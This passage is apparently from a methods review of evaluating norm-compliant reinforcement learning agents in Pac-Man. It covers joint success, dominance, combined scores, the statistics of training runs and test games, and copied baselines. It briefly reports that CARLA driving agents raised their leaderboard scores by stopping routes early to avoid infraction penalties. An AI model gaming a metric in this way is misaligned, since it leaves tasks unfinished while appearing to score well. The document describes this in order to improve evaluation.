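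The averages do set limits. If W is the win rate, v the average number of violations per game and M the most that can occur in one game, then

W − v ≤ J ≤ min(W, 1 − v/M),

with 0 as the lower limit if W − v is negative. The lower limit assumes that every violation spoils a different win. The upper one assumes that the violations fall in lost games or crowd into as few games as possible. The published Pac-Man figures give these ranges:

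| Norm base | Agent | Win rate | Violations per game | Possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Norm-blind, DQN | 84.2% | 3.7116 | 0–7.2% |
| Vegan | NRB, DQN | 93.1% | 0.0089 | 92.2–93.1% |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 0.06 | 83–89% |
| Vegan | Policy fix | 88% | 0.19 | 69–88% |
| Vegetarian | NRB, DQN | 89.9% | 0.0528 | 84.6–89.9% |
| Vegetarian | NRB, PPO | 87.7% | 0.0238 | 85.3–87.7% |

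The range for the Vegan DQN agent is so narrow that the missing figure hardly matters, but the range for the policy fix spans 19 percentage points. Under Vegetarian, the ranges for DQN and PPO overlap, so either could have the higher joint success.

Estimating joint success by multiplying the win rate by the share of games without violations assumes that winning and breaking a norm are unrelated. In Pac-Man they are probably related, because a game that ends after ten moves gives the agent little chance to eat a ghost. Violations may therefore cluster in longer games, which are more often wins. Counting joint success directly takes no extra test games, since researchers only need to record both outcomes for each game.

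Reporting the share of trials with each combination of task outcome and compliance, as Peng and colleagues do, is better still. There are four: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. From these shares, readers can calculate the win rate, the share of games with a violation and joint success. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language models on aircraft emergencies, uses three categories: successful, safe but incomplete, and unsafe. Three categories are easier to read, but they group a flight that completed every goal and broke one rule with one that failed at everything.

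Joint success and task success can also move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues gave their penalised agents an extra reward for each step towards the current goal. The CNN agents' task success on familiar layouts rose from 16.0% to 54.7%, but their joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%. For the MLP agents, task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0%, and joint success only from 8.0% to 8.7%. With the extra reward, the agents started moving again but did not reliably learn the norms. There was only one training run per norm, so the CNN agents' drop could be due to chance, but joint success did not clearly improve for either network.

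Joint success works well as a headline figure for Vegan and Vegetarian, but it ignores the score and treats eating one ghost the same as eating four. Where norms conflict, as in HungryVegan, the share of games won with only the required violations has to replace it.

### Dominance and trade-off plots

One agent may do better than another on some measures and worse on others. An agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every reported measure and better on at least one. The table below shows six invented agents tested on the same norm base.

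| Agent | Win rate | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.40 |
| B | 90% | 0.10 |
| C | 88% | 0.12 |
| D | 84% | 0.08 |
| E | 80% | 0.02 |
| F | 20% | 0.01 |

B dominates C on these two measures because it wins more games and breaks the norm less often. This is the only case of dominance in the table, so A, B, D, E and F form the trade-off frontier. On a plot with violations on the horizontal axis and wins on the vertical axis, the frontier runs from the lower left to the upper right, and C lies below and to the right of B.

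F is on the frontier even though it loses four games out of five. A nearly idle agent can always reach the frontier by committing the fewest violations, so being undominated is weak evidence that an agent is good. Dominance rules out some agents, but choosing among the rest requires judging how much a violation matters.

If a reader subtracts k percentage points of win rate for each violation per game, A ranks first when k is below about 17, B from there to 125, E from 125 to 6,000, and F above that. These switching points are often easier to discuss than an abstract weight. Preferring F to E means giving up 60 points of win rate to prevent one violation in every hundred games, which few people would want for Pac-Man but some might for a dangerous machine. D doesn't rank first for any k, even though no agent dominates it. Someone who needs fewer than 0.1 violations per game and as many wins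 as possible would still choose D, but could overlook it in a table that ranked agents by a weighted sum alone.

Dominance also depends on which measures a paper includes. If C had a higher ghost-free score than B, B would no longer dominate C once that column was added. Dominance becomes rarer as a table gains columns, and an author could keep a weak method from being dominated by adding a measure on which it happens to lead. Researchers should therefore choose the measures before they see the results.

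*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) combines dominance with a limit on unsafe behaviour. Every agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that stays within it. Among equally trained agents within the limit, one dominates another if it is better on either reward or the rate of unsafe events during training and no worse on the other.

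In their own results across 18 simulated robot tasks, an algorithm called CPO earned 78% as much reward as plain PPO, and its excess over the safety limit was 59% of PPO's. Versions of PPO and TRPO with self-adjusting penalties kept close to the limit but earned only 24% and 33% of PPO's reward, respectively. Under the rule, CPO ranks below both. Neither of those two dominates the other, because the TRPO version earned more reward while the PPO version had slightly fewer unsafe events in training.

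*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast training of safe agents, also applies the limit before comparing rewards. The winner in each environment is the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. This excludes reckless agents, but a difference as small as 24.9 versus 25.1 can decide whether an agent is eligible to win. F would also pass any such limit, so comparisons of norm-aware agents need a minimum win rate as well.

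A single point understates what a method with adjustable settings can do. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler plotted the trials from their search for penalty weights and highlighted those that no other trial dominated. These trials form a frontier for the NRB, which researchers can draw from the search log without extra training. A policy fix would have a frontier too if researchers varied the plan length and the window. Comparing the frontiers shows where each method does better, which is more informative than comparing one hand-picked setting of each, since that can make either method look better. The highlighted trials benefit from luck, so the final plot should use results from newly trained agents.

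### One score or several

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning usually report expected reward and expected cost, but there is no general rule for how much extra cost a gain in reward justifies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) argue instead for a single measure, the safe goal count. It is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal while keeping every cost within a set budget. Their safe goal rate measures how quickly this count grows. Both measures stay comparable when rewards drop only because the safe route has become longer, and they are less sensitive to extreme episodes than average cost is.

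The single figure makes their results easy to read. In a maze with one room, the best rival algorithms ended training with safe goal rates above 80%, against about 70% for the new method. Only the new method exceeded 60% with two rooms, or 30% with three. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned their own method but ran most of the rivals with default settings, and no choice of metric corrects for that.

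The safe goal count still depends on a judgement about trade-offs. The budget was 5, with a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area, so an episode with five such steps counts in full and one with six does not count at all. The metric's insensitivity to extreme episodes is also a drawback, since an episode with six forbidden steps counts the same as one with six hundred. And because the count runs throughout training, an agent that learns quickly can score higher than one that ends up safer.

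Combined scores can reward the wrong behaviour. On the public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, the driving score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7. A car that stops after 60% of the route with one infraction scores 60 × 0.7 = 42. If it drives on and finishes with two more infractions, it scores 100 × 0.7³ ≈ 34. Agents did gain by stopping early, and version 2.1 of the leaderboard changed the penalty to encourage finishing the route. Separate columns for route completion and infractions would have shown that agents were avoiding infractions by leaving routes unfinished.

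The selection score ζ has a similar weakness. Under Vegan, a Pac-Man that walks straight into a ghost scores about −500 but breaks no norm, so its ζ is about 9.7. The trained Vegan agent gets 10.5 and the norm-blind one 1.6. This does little harm in a search, where only the top trial matters, but in a results table ζ would make a useless agent look almost as good as the best one.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping task and safety separate in the agent's objective. A designer who combines them has to choose a penalty, and cannot check before training whether it will produce the desired level of safety. They add that beyond some point, more safety usually brings no practical benefit, which a limit can express better than a weighted sum. This second argument also applies to reporting. If 0.01 violations per game is already good enough, a combined score that keeps improving as violations fall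 further will rank the wrong agent higher. In their experiments, however, Ray and colleagues merged every kind of unsafe event into one cost, which would be a mistake for norms with different priorities.

Picking a winner automatically, as in a search or on a leaderboard, requires a single score. Separate measures are better for a published comparison, because readers can combine them in any way they choose but can't recover them from a combined score. Authors can also add a ranking if they fixed the formula beforehand and show how the order changes with the weights.

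### A minimum reporting table

The Pac-Man table in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) is close to a good format. For each norm base, it lists the percentage of games won, the average and maximum score, the average number of blue and orange ghosts eaten, and the average time. The list below keeps most of these and adds the information needed to distinguish compliance from inaction. The first row of results should be for a norm-blind agent scored against the same norms, to show how often the norms would be broken without any intervention.

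| Column | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Exposes agents that comply by doing nothing or by losing early |
| Violations per game, separately for each norm | Keeps a minor norm from hiding failures on an important one |
| Ideal number of violations for each norm | Zero is the wrong target when norms conflict |
| Occasions on which each norm applied | Distinguishes an agent that resists temptation from one that never meets it |
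| Joint success, or wins with only the required violations | Readers can't calculate it from the averages |
| Average score | Captures speed and partial progress, which the win rate ignores |
| Score ceiling under the norm base | Stops a compliant agent from looking weak for points it may not earn |
| Ghosts eaten, forbidden and permitted | Lets readers remove the ghost points and see whether the agent uses its permissions |
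| Steps per game | Reveals waiting and long detours |

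## How many training runs and test games a comparison needs

Every number in a results table is an estimate. It would change if researchers trained new agents with the same method or tested the same agents on new games. A comparison needs enough training runs and test games to keep these chance differences well below the gap between the methods.

### Two sources of chance

Each training run has its own random seed, a number that sets the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce agents of very different quality. A trained agent then has lucky and unlucky games, because the ghosts move at random. If n agents play m test games each, the variance of their average result is

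σ_agents² / n + σ_games² / (n · m).

Here σ_agents is the standard deviation of the agents' true averages, and σ_games is the standard deviation of one agent's results across games. Adding test games shrinks only the second term, while adding agents shrinks both.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained 20 agents for each entry in their main results and tested each agent on 10,000 games. The Vegan DQN agents won 93% of their games. Over 200,000 games, chance in the test games contributes a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.06 percentage points to that figure. If the agents' true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, differences between training runs would contribute 0.67 points, over ten times as much. The published tables give only averages, so readers can't tell how much the agents differed.

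Adam and Eiter played 1,000 games per setting with two trained policies, but only one of the policies could see when ghosts were scared, so there was one agent of each kind. Their results show what the planner did for those two agents, but not how much its effect would vary across other agents trained in the same way. That may be enough for someone who has to correct an agent already in use, but it doesn't show that one method is generally better than another.

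Researchers can separate real variation between agents from test luck. For an agent with a win rate of p over m test games, test luck adds a variance of about p(1 − p)/m. Subtracting this from the variance in measured win rates leaves an estimate of the real variation. In a similar calculation for small grid worlds, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) attributed 16% of the variance between runs to test noise for a network with memory, and 37% for one without. The share was larger without memory because those runs had learned almost identically and so varied little. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found no detectable difference between training runs of the robot model π0.5 beyond what repeated tests of one model would produce, but runs of another method, Diffusion Policy, varied much more. The number of runs a comparison needs therefore depends on the method.

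### What test games can settle

Suppose one agent wins 88% of 1,000 games and another wins 89%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The observed difference of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to 3.8 points, which includes zero. Each agent would have to play about 16,000 games to give an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference. Even then, the result would apply only to the two trained agents tested.

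A thousand games are enough to detect larger effects. In Adam and Eiter's largest maze, with a window radius of 5, the Vegan win rate rose from 78% with one-step plans to 88% with six-step plans, a gap of about six standard errors. Violations are harder to compare because they are rare. In the medium maze, the agent ate between 0.02 and 0.05 ghosts per game, depending on the planner's settings, or roughly 20 to 50 ghosts over a thousand games. Counts of 20 and 30 differ by 10, with a standard error of about 7, so they don't show which setting is better.

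Some settings had no violations at all. Adam and Eiter report full compliance with the vegetarian rule in the medium maze. If an agent breaks a norm in a share p of its games, the chance of seeing no violation in N games is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If an agent completes 1,000 test games without breaking the norm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 0.3% of games. An agent that breaks the norm in 0.2% of its games has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 games without a violation. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 games without a violation.

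The same reasoning applies to training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 agents per method. It calculates that if none of the 50 shows a certain outcome, a new run could still have up to a 7.1% chance of showing it. With 20 runs, the same calculation gives 16%. The 20 HungryPenaltyVegan DQN agents always stopped after eating a ghost in their test games. This is very strong evidence about those agents, but up to one in six new agents could still fail.

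### An interval over training runs

To account for differences between agents, researchers should first reduce each training run to one number, such as its win rate over all test games. They can then calculate an interval from these numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula:

average ± t · s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n results and t is a factor that depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with five runs and 2.09 with 20.

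Suppose five agents play 10,000 games each and win 93%, 91%, 94%, 82% and 90% of them. The average is 90% and s is 4.7 points, so the interval is

90 ± 2.78 × 4.7 / √5 ≈ 90 ± 5.9 points.

If researchers treated the 50,000 games as independent, they would get 90 ± 0.26 points, an interval over 20 times too narrow. All 10,000 games by the same agent depend on how well that agent happened to learn, so they aren't 10,000 separate pieces of evidence about the training method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends summarising each independent run by one number.

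A single training run can give a misleading result even when the effect is statistically significant. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and measured how strongly one factor influenced its behaviour. The effect was significant in every run, but the estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

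Average violation counts are especially sensitive to a single bad agent. The Vegan DQN agents ate 0.0089 ghosts per game and the PPO agents ate 0.0048. Over 200,000 games each, that is about 1,780 ghosts against 960, a gap of 16 standard errors if each ghost eaten were an independent event. But the DQN average would also be 0.0089 if 19 agents ate 0.005 ghosts per game and one ate 0.083. The confidence interval over runs would then be roughly 0.001 to 0.017, which includes the PPO average. We can't tell from the published averages whether DQN is generally less compliant or produced one bad agent.

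With such lopsided results, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a bootstrap interval is often more reliable than the formula. A computer draws n agents at random from the n that were trained, allowing repeats, and records their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. It has to draw whole agents, because drawing individual games would bring back pseudoreplication. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of runs, since it can't represent a kind of failure that none of them showed.

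### How many runs are enough

Concern about small numbers of runs goes back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). They trained TRPO ten times with identical settings on a simulated running task, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test found a significant difference (p = 0.0016). This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Many papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

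A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of runs with a power analysis, which calculates how likely an experiment is to detect a difference of a given size. The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to its own measured standard deviation of about 5 points. It finds that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99.

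The table shows what different numbers of runs can achieve with the same standard deviation. The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest numbers.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for one method (points) | Difference detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | ± 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 20 | ± 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 50 | ± 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | ± 1.0 | 2.0 |

For Vegan, the DQN agents' win rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the PPO agents'. Twenty runs per algorithm would have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size if the standard deviation between agents was at most about 4.3 points. Detecting a 1-point difference with a standard deviation of 5 points would take almost 400 runs per algorithm.

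Most of the gain in precision comes from the first few training runs. *CRAX* trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. On average, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. But a small sample can make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the margin of error was smaller with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

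Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how reliable published comparisons were. They ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and simulated smaller experiments by sampling from those runs. Papers typically used 3 to 10 runs, but a reliable median score across the games took 50 to 100. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the size of each difference rather than labelling results "significant" or "not significant", since a real difference can fail to reach significance when there are few runs, and a trivial one can reach it when there are very many.

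A confidence interval for the average doesn't show how much individual agents vary, because it shrinks as researchers add runs while the variation between agents stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. Only about 32% of the results were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, around 30% of PPO runs failed, and those failures fell outside one standard deviation of the average.

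A comparison should report the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance across training runs, which matter more than the average to someone who will train and use a single agent. Twenty runs give only a rough idea of these extremes, because there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 agents is among the worst 5% that the training method would produce. A plot with one dot per agent would show the spread and any outliers.

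Testing many norm bases and measures also makes chance findings more likely. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore required stronger evidence when it ran more tests, and reported a correction across all 290 of them. Naming one or two main measures in advance could reduce the problem when comparing norm-aware agents.

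### Reporting the best run

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report both an average and a best trial for the agents that learned the hungry rule from images:

| Image-trained Hungry agents | Average | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65.23% | 85.75% |
| Missed deadlines per game | 0.1386 | 0.0740 |
| Score | 1,260 | 1,500 |

The paper concludes from the best trial that agents trained on images can match those trained on features. This is a fair conclusion about what is possible, but the feature-trained DQN agents won 82% of their games on average, and a typical image-trained agent did much worse. The two published figures don't show why. The image-trained agents' average of about 65% could mean either that a quarter of them never won and the rest matched the best, or that most won about 65% of their games.

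Comparing methods by their best runs favours methods whose results vary more and those with more runs. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Suppose one method wins 88% of its games on average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another wins 80% with a standard deviation of 8. The first method's best run out of 20 would be expected to win about 92% of its games and the second's about 95%, although the first method is usually better.

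Agarwal and colleagues found that the paper on the CURL algorithm made it look better than DER by reporting maximum scores. When they scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published results. Choosing the best moment within one training run causes a similar bias. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the return of a typical DQN run still fluctuated near the end of training, with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points depending on the version and task.

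The best run matters to someone who plans to train 20 agents and use only the best one. In that case, every method needs the same number of runs, the training budget should include all 20, and the chosen agent should play new test games. For videos and other examples of play, a typical agent is more informative. *WATERFALL* (2026) shows the run whose average return is closest to the median of all runs.

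### When many runs seem unaffordable

The main objection to all this is the computing time it takes. Agarwal and colleagues note that just five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore propose methods for drawing more reliable conclusions from a few runs, including the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This gives a more stable estimate but is a poor way to measure violations. In the earlier example, it would discard the one agent that ate 0.083 ghosts per game and give an average of 0.005, hiding the agent a user would most want to know about.

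Pac-Man needs much less compute. Training 20 agents for each of the 14 combinations of norm base and algorithm in the main results takes about 1,090 core-hours, roughly a tenth of what the search for penalty weights takes. A group with enough compute for that search can also do 20 final runs per combination. Faster simulators help too. *CRAX* runs its environments on a GPU, and its full set of experiments took two weeks, compared with an estimated nearly a year on an older benchmark.

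For planners, testing is the larger cost. If one agent needs about 15 hours for 10,000 games, testing 20 agents that thoroughly would take 300. But 20 agents could play 500 games each in the same 15 hours. For a fixed amount of computation, the most precise average comes from giving each agent about

m = (σ_games / σ_agents) · √(cost of training an agent / cost of a test game)

test games. If single games vary ten times as much as agents do, this gives about 580 games for a planner added to a norm-blind agent that took 5 hours to train. For a Vegan NRB agent, whose training lasts about 25,000 games, it gives about 1,600. Measuring rare violations for each individual agent takes more games than this.

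Researchers can also use fewer training runs by testing each norm-blind agent with and without the planner and calculating the interval from the differences. Some agents play better than others, but much of that variation cancels out because each agent is compared with itself. Using the same seeds for DQN and PPO would help much less, because the two algorithms soon make different moves and learn from different experiences.

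Researchers who lack the resources for even five runs can still publish each run's result and limit their claims to the agents they tested. Agarwal and colleagues urge everyone to publish individual runs so that later researchers can calculate intervals or add more runs. For the Pac-Man agents, this would take one small file with 20 rows for each combination of norm base and algorithm.

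## Using published results as the baseline

Rerunning a rival method takes time, so researchers often copy its results from an earlier paper. These published baselines support a ranking only if both experiments use the same board, underlying agent, norms and counting method. The Pac-Man papers repeatedly rely on such baselines, and the choice of source paper can determine whether a method ranks first or last.

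### The 2026 comparison table

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler compare their NRB agents with OFTEN-DEEPRL and policy fixes on two norm bases:

| Method | Norm base | Win rate | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRB with PPO | Vegan | 89.23% | 838.69 | 0.005 |
| NRB with DQN | Vegan | 93.06% | 868.94 | 0.009 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 824.84 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 792.63 | 0.19 |
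| NRB with PPO | Vegetarian | 87.68% | 963.06 | 0.024 |
| NRB with DQN | Vegetarian | 89.92% | 1,213.73 | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139.45 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 899.71 | 0.05 |

The four NRB rows come from the 2026 paper's own tests. The other four were copied from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who introduced OFTEN-DEEPRL at the ECAI conference in October 2025. These include the policy-fix rows, for which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied the method to a deep reinforcement learning agent. Adam and Eiter, who introduced policy fixes, had used an ordinary Q-learning agent. Adam and Eiter also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Tappler co-wrote both the 2025 and 2026 papers.

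On Vegan, both NRB agents dominate both rivals on the three measures. DQN's lead is clear on each measure, but PPO leads OFTEN-DEEPRL in wins by only 0.23 percentage points. OFTEN-DEEPRL's 89% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 88.5% to 89.5%. A more precise figure could therefore put OFTEN-DEEPRL ahead in wins, and PPO would no longer dominate it, although PPO would still lead in violations.

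On Vegetarian, neither NRB agent dominates OFTEN-DEEPRL. DQN wins more games and scores more points but eats more forbidden ghosts. PPO eats slightly fewer forbidden ghosts and wins about as often, but scores 176 points less. Policy fixes come last on wins and score, and both PPO and OFTEN-DEEPRL dominate them. Whether DQN also dominates them depends on rounding again, because its 0.0528 violations are more than the 0.05 for policy fixes but the same to two decimal places.

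Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler write that their agents "mostly" produce better results in score and violations. That is accurate, since the NRB agent is ahead in 13 of the 16 comparisons between each NRB agent and each rival on those two measures. In their conclusion they go further and write that the approach surpasses comparable techniques, but the Vegetarian rows support this only with some judgement about how much a violation matters.

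### Ranking the Vegetarian agents

The paper already contains such a judgement in ζ, the selection score from the search for penalty weights. Applying it to the Vegetarian rows takes three assumptions. The score is the plain total of points, without discounting. Pac-Man can eat at most two forbidden ghosts per game. The norm has rank 1, so its compliance counts b times as much as the score. The formula is then

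ζ = S / 1,795 + b · (1 − v / 2),

where S is the average score and v the number of violations per game.

| Method | ζ at b = 2 | ζ at b = 10 | ζ at b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRB with DQN | 2.62 | 10.41 | 49.35 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 2.60 | 10.48 | 49.88 |
| NRB with PPO | 2.51 | 10.42 | 49.94 |
| Policy fixes | 2.45 | 10.25 | 49.25 |

DQN leads when b is below about 3.6, OFTEN-DEEPRL leads from there to about 33, and PPO leads above that. The rival method, OFTEN-DEEPRL, therefore leads at b = 10, the value that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used in their own search.

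The switching points are easier to judge in game points. DQN scores 74 points more than OFTEN-DEEPRL and eats 0.023 more forbidden ghosts per game, so it ranks higher only if avoiding one forbidden ghost is worth less than about 3,200 points. PPO scores 176 points less than OFTEN-DEEPRL and eats 0.006 fewer forbidden ghosts per game, so it ranks higher only if avoiding one is worth more than about 29,000 points, which is 16 times the highest possible score.

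Because of rounding, OFTEN-DEEPRL's reported 0.03 violations could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. This puts the lower switching point between 3.0 and 4.6, and the upper one anywhere from about 18 to 160. OFTEN-DEEPRL leads at b = 10 throughout that range, so rounding alone can't overturn the result. However, if the norm had rank 2, compliance would count b² times as much, or 100 times at b = 10, and PPO would lead on the printed figures.

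The ranking also depends on treating permitted points as valuable. PPO's score is low mostly because it leaves blue ghosts uneaten. On wins and violations alone, the two agents are nearly equal, as PPO has 87.68% wins and 0.024 violations, and OFTEN-DEEPRL has 88% wins and 0.03 violations.

Chance could also account for some of these gaps. If OFTEN-DEEPRL played 1,000 test games, its 0.03 violations per game correspond to about 30 ghosts, with a standard error of about 5.5 from variation between games. Over the same number of games, PPO's rate would give 24 ghosts, a difference that chance could plausibly explain, while DQN's would give 53, which is too many to attribute to variation between games. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs, and the 1,000 games are an assumption because the comparison does not give the number of test games.

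### What the copied rows leave out

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe their own experiment in detail, but for the four copied rows they give none of the following:

- the maze and the number of ghosts
- the number of training steps
- the number of trained agents and test games
- the plan length and window size behind the policy fixes
- the effort that went into tuning
- the results of a norm-blind agent in the rivals' experiment

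TU Wien's public record of the 2025 paper also lacks the full text, so readers have to look for these facts in the proceedings or ask the authors.

Judging by the scores, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues probably used a board about the size of the 5 × 18 one. On the 20 × 11 board of earlier papers, agents that obey the vegan rule and win about 91% of their games score around 1,210 points. OFTEN-DEEPRL wins 89% but scores only 825, close to the 839 points of the NRB agent with PPO, which wins the same share on the 5 × 18 board. The score can't show whether the ghosts started in the same places, moved in the same way or stayed scared for the same length of time.

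The difference in training budgets is a more serious problem. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that their agents had more environment steps, but argue that planning slows down training for the competing methods. This is a reasonable reply for OFTEN-DEEPRL, but it doesn't apply to a policy fix in its original form, which plans only after training.

The reply would be stronger if it gave the rivals' training steps or hours. Without them, readers can't tell whether the NRB agents used twice as many steps or a hundred times as many, or whether slower planning offsets the difference. The easiest remedy is to train NRB agents for only as many steps as each rival had and add the results to the table. If these agents still had fewer violations, the larger budget could not explain the lead.

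### How far a baseline can move

Policy fixes have published results from two experiments, and the figures differ widely. The results below from Adam and Eiter are for their hungry agent, which can see when ghosts are scared. These runs used six-step plans and a window radius of 5 cells on the 20 × 11 board.

| Norm base | Source | Win rate | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
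| Vegan | Adam and Eiter | 95% | 1,257 | 0.02 |
| Vegan | Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegetarian | Adam and Eiter | 90% | 1,340 | 0.00 |
| Vegetarian | Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

Under Vegan, the violation count is over nine times as high in the later experiment. The smaller board has fewer pellets, which explains most of the fall in score but not all of it. On the larger board, the Vegan agent reached 92% of the highest score possible without eating ghosts. On the 5 × 18 board, 793 points would be 80% of the corresponding maximum.

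If Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler had copied the policy-fix figures from Adam and Eiter, the policy fix would have had the highest win rate in the table under Vegan, and neither NRB agent would have dominated it. Under Vegetarian, the policy fix would have moved from last place to first with no change to the method. It would have had the most wins, the highest score and the fewest violations, so it would have dominated both NRB agents and OFTEN-DEEPRL.

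Copying from the later experiment was the better choice, because it used deep reinforcement learning and probably a board of similar size. Under Vegan, OFTEN-DEEPRL has between six and seven times as many violations as the NRB agent with DQN, but the policy fix's result changed by an even larger factor when the set-up changed. If the boards or the underlying agents differ between OFTEN-DEEPRL and the NRB, the set-up alone might therefore explain the gap between them.

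The planner's settings probably do not explain the shift. Adam and Eiter tested eight combinations of plan length and window radius on each of two boards. Under Vegan, no combination produced more than 0.09 violations per game, even on the largest board with four ghosts. The one-step plans on the 20 × 11 board produced at most 0.05. So a short plan alone does not lead to a rate near 0.19 on those boards.

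The underlying agent is a more likely cause. Before any correction, Adam and Eiter's agent ate 1.65 ghosts per game, while the norm-blind DQN agent of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler ate 3.71 on the small board. If Lopez-Miguel and colleagues started from an agent similar to the DQN agent, their planner had over twice as many ghosts to save. The planner would then have left 5% of the original violations in the later experiment, compared with 1% in the earlier one. On these assumptions, the difference between the agents accounts for a factor of a little over two, leaving a factor of about four for the board and everything else.

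Existing data may separate the two causes. Adam and Eiter also tested a smaller board that is not in their printed table, with two ghosts and 20 × 7 cells. Removing an outer wall one cell thick leaves 18 × 5, so this is very probably the maze that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler call 5 × 18. Adam and Eiter state that all their experimental data is in a public repository. If the violation count for Vegan on that board is close to 0.02, the board matters little and the deep agent is the most likely cause, but if it is close to 0.19, the board is responsible.

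### Comparing across mazes

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also compare their Vegan results with those of two older methods. They report fewer violations per game than the 0.03 in Noothigattu and colleagues' *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019) and the 0.02 and 0.04 of the normative supervisor. The older methods were tested on a larger version of the maze, where Neufeld and colleagues argue that ghosts are easier to avoid. An agent with fewer violations on the smaller, harder maze would presumably also have fewer on the larger one.

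A comparison with published results can work without a matching set-up if every important difference puts the new method at a disadvantage. The maze probably does, but the difference in training favours the new method. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues trained the agent used with their supervisor on 250 games. The Vegan DQN agent trained on roughly 25,000 and used a neural network instead of a simple weighted sum of features. Its lower violation count could come from the restraining bolt, the network or the extra training.

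Of the two older figures for the supervisor, 0.043 is a more relevant baseline than 0.02 for a method meant to restrain an agent that would otherwise eat ghosts often. The 0.02 comes from an agent that could not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones and avoided both. It ate only 0.067 ghosts per game without the supervisor, which prevented about 70% of those violations. The 0.043, which the 2026 paper rounds to 0.04, comes from an agent that ate 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor, which prevented about 98% of them.

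Noothigattu and colleagues' 0.03 comes from 100 test games, according to Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, so it represents about three ghosts. With so few ghosts, any true rate from about 0.006 to 0.09 per game is plausible, and that range includes the 0.0089 of the NRB agent with DQN. The supervisor's figures come from 1,000 games and about 20 or 43 ghosts, enough to rule out luck in the test games as the reason for the NRB agents' lower count.

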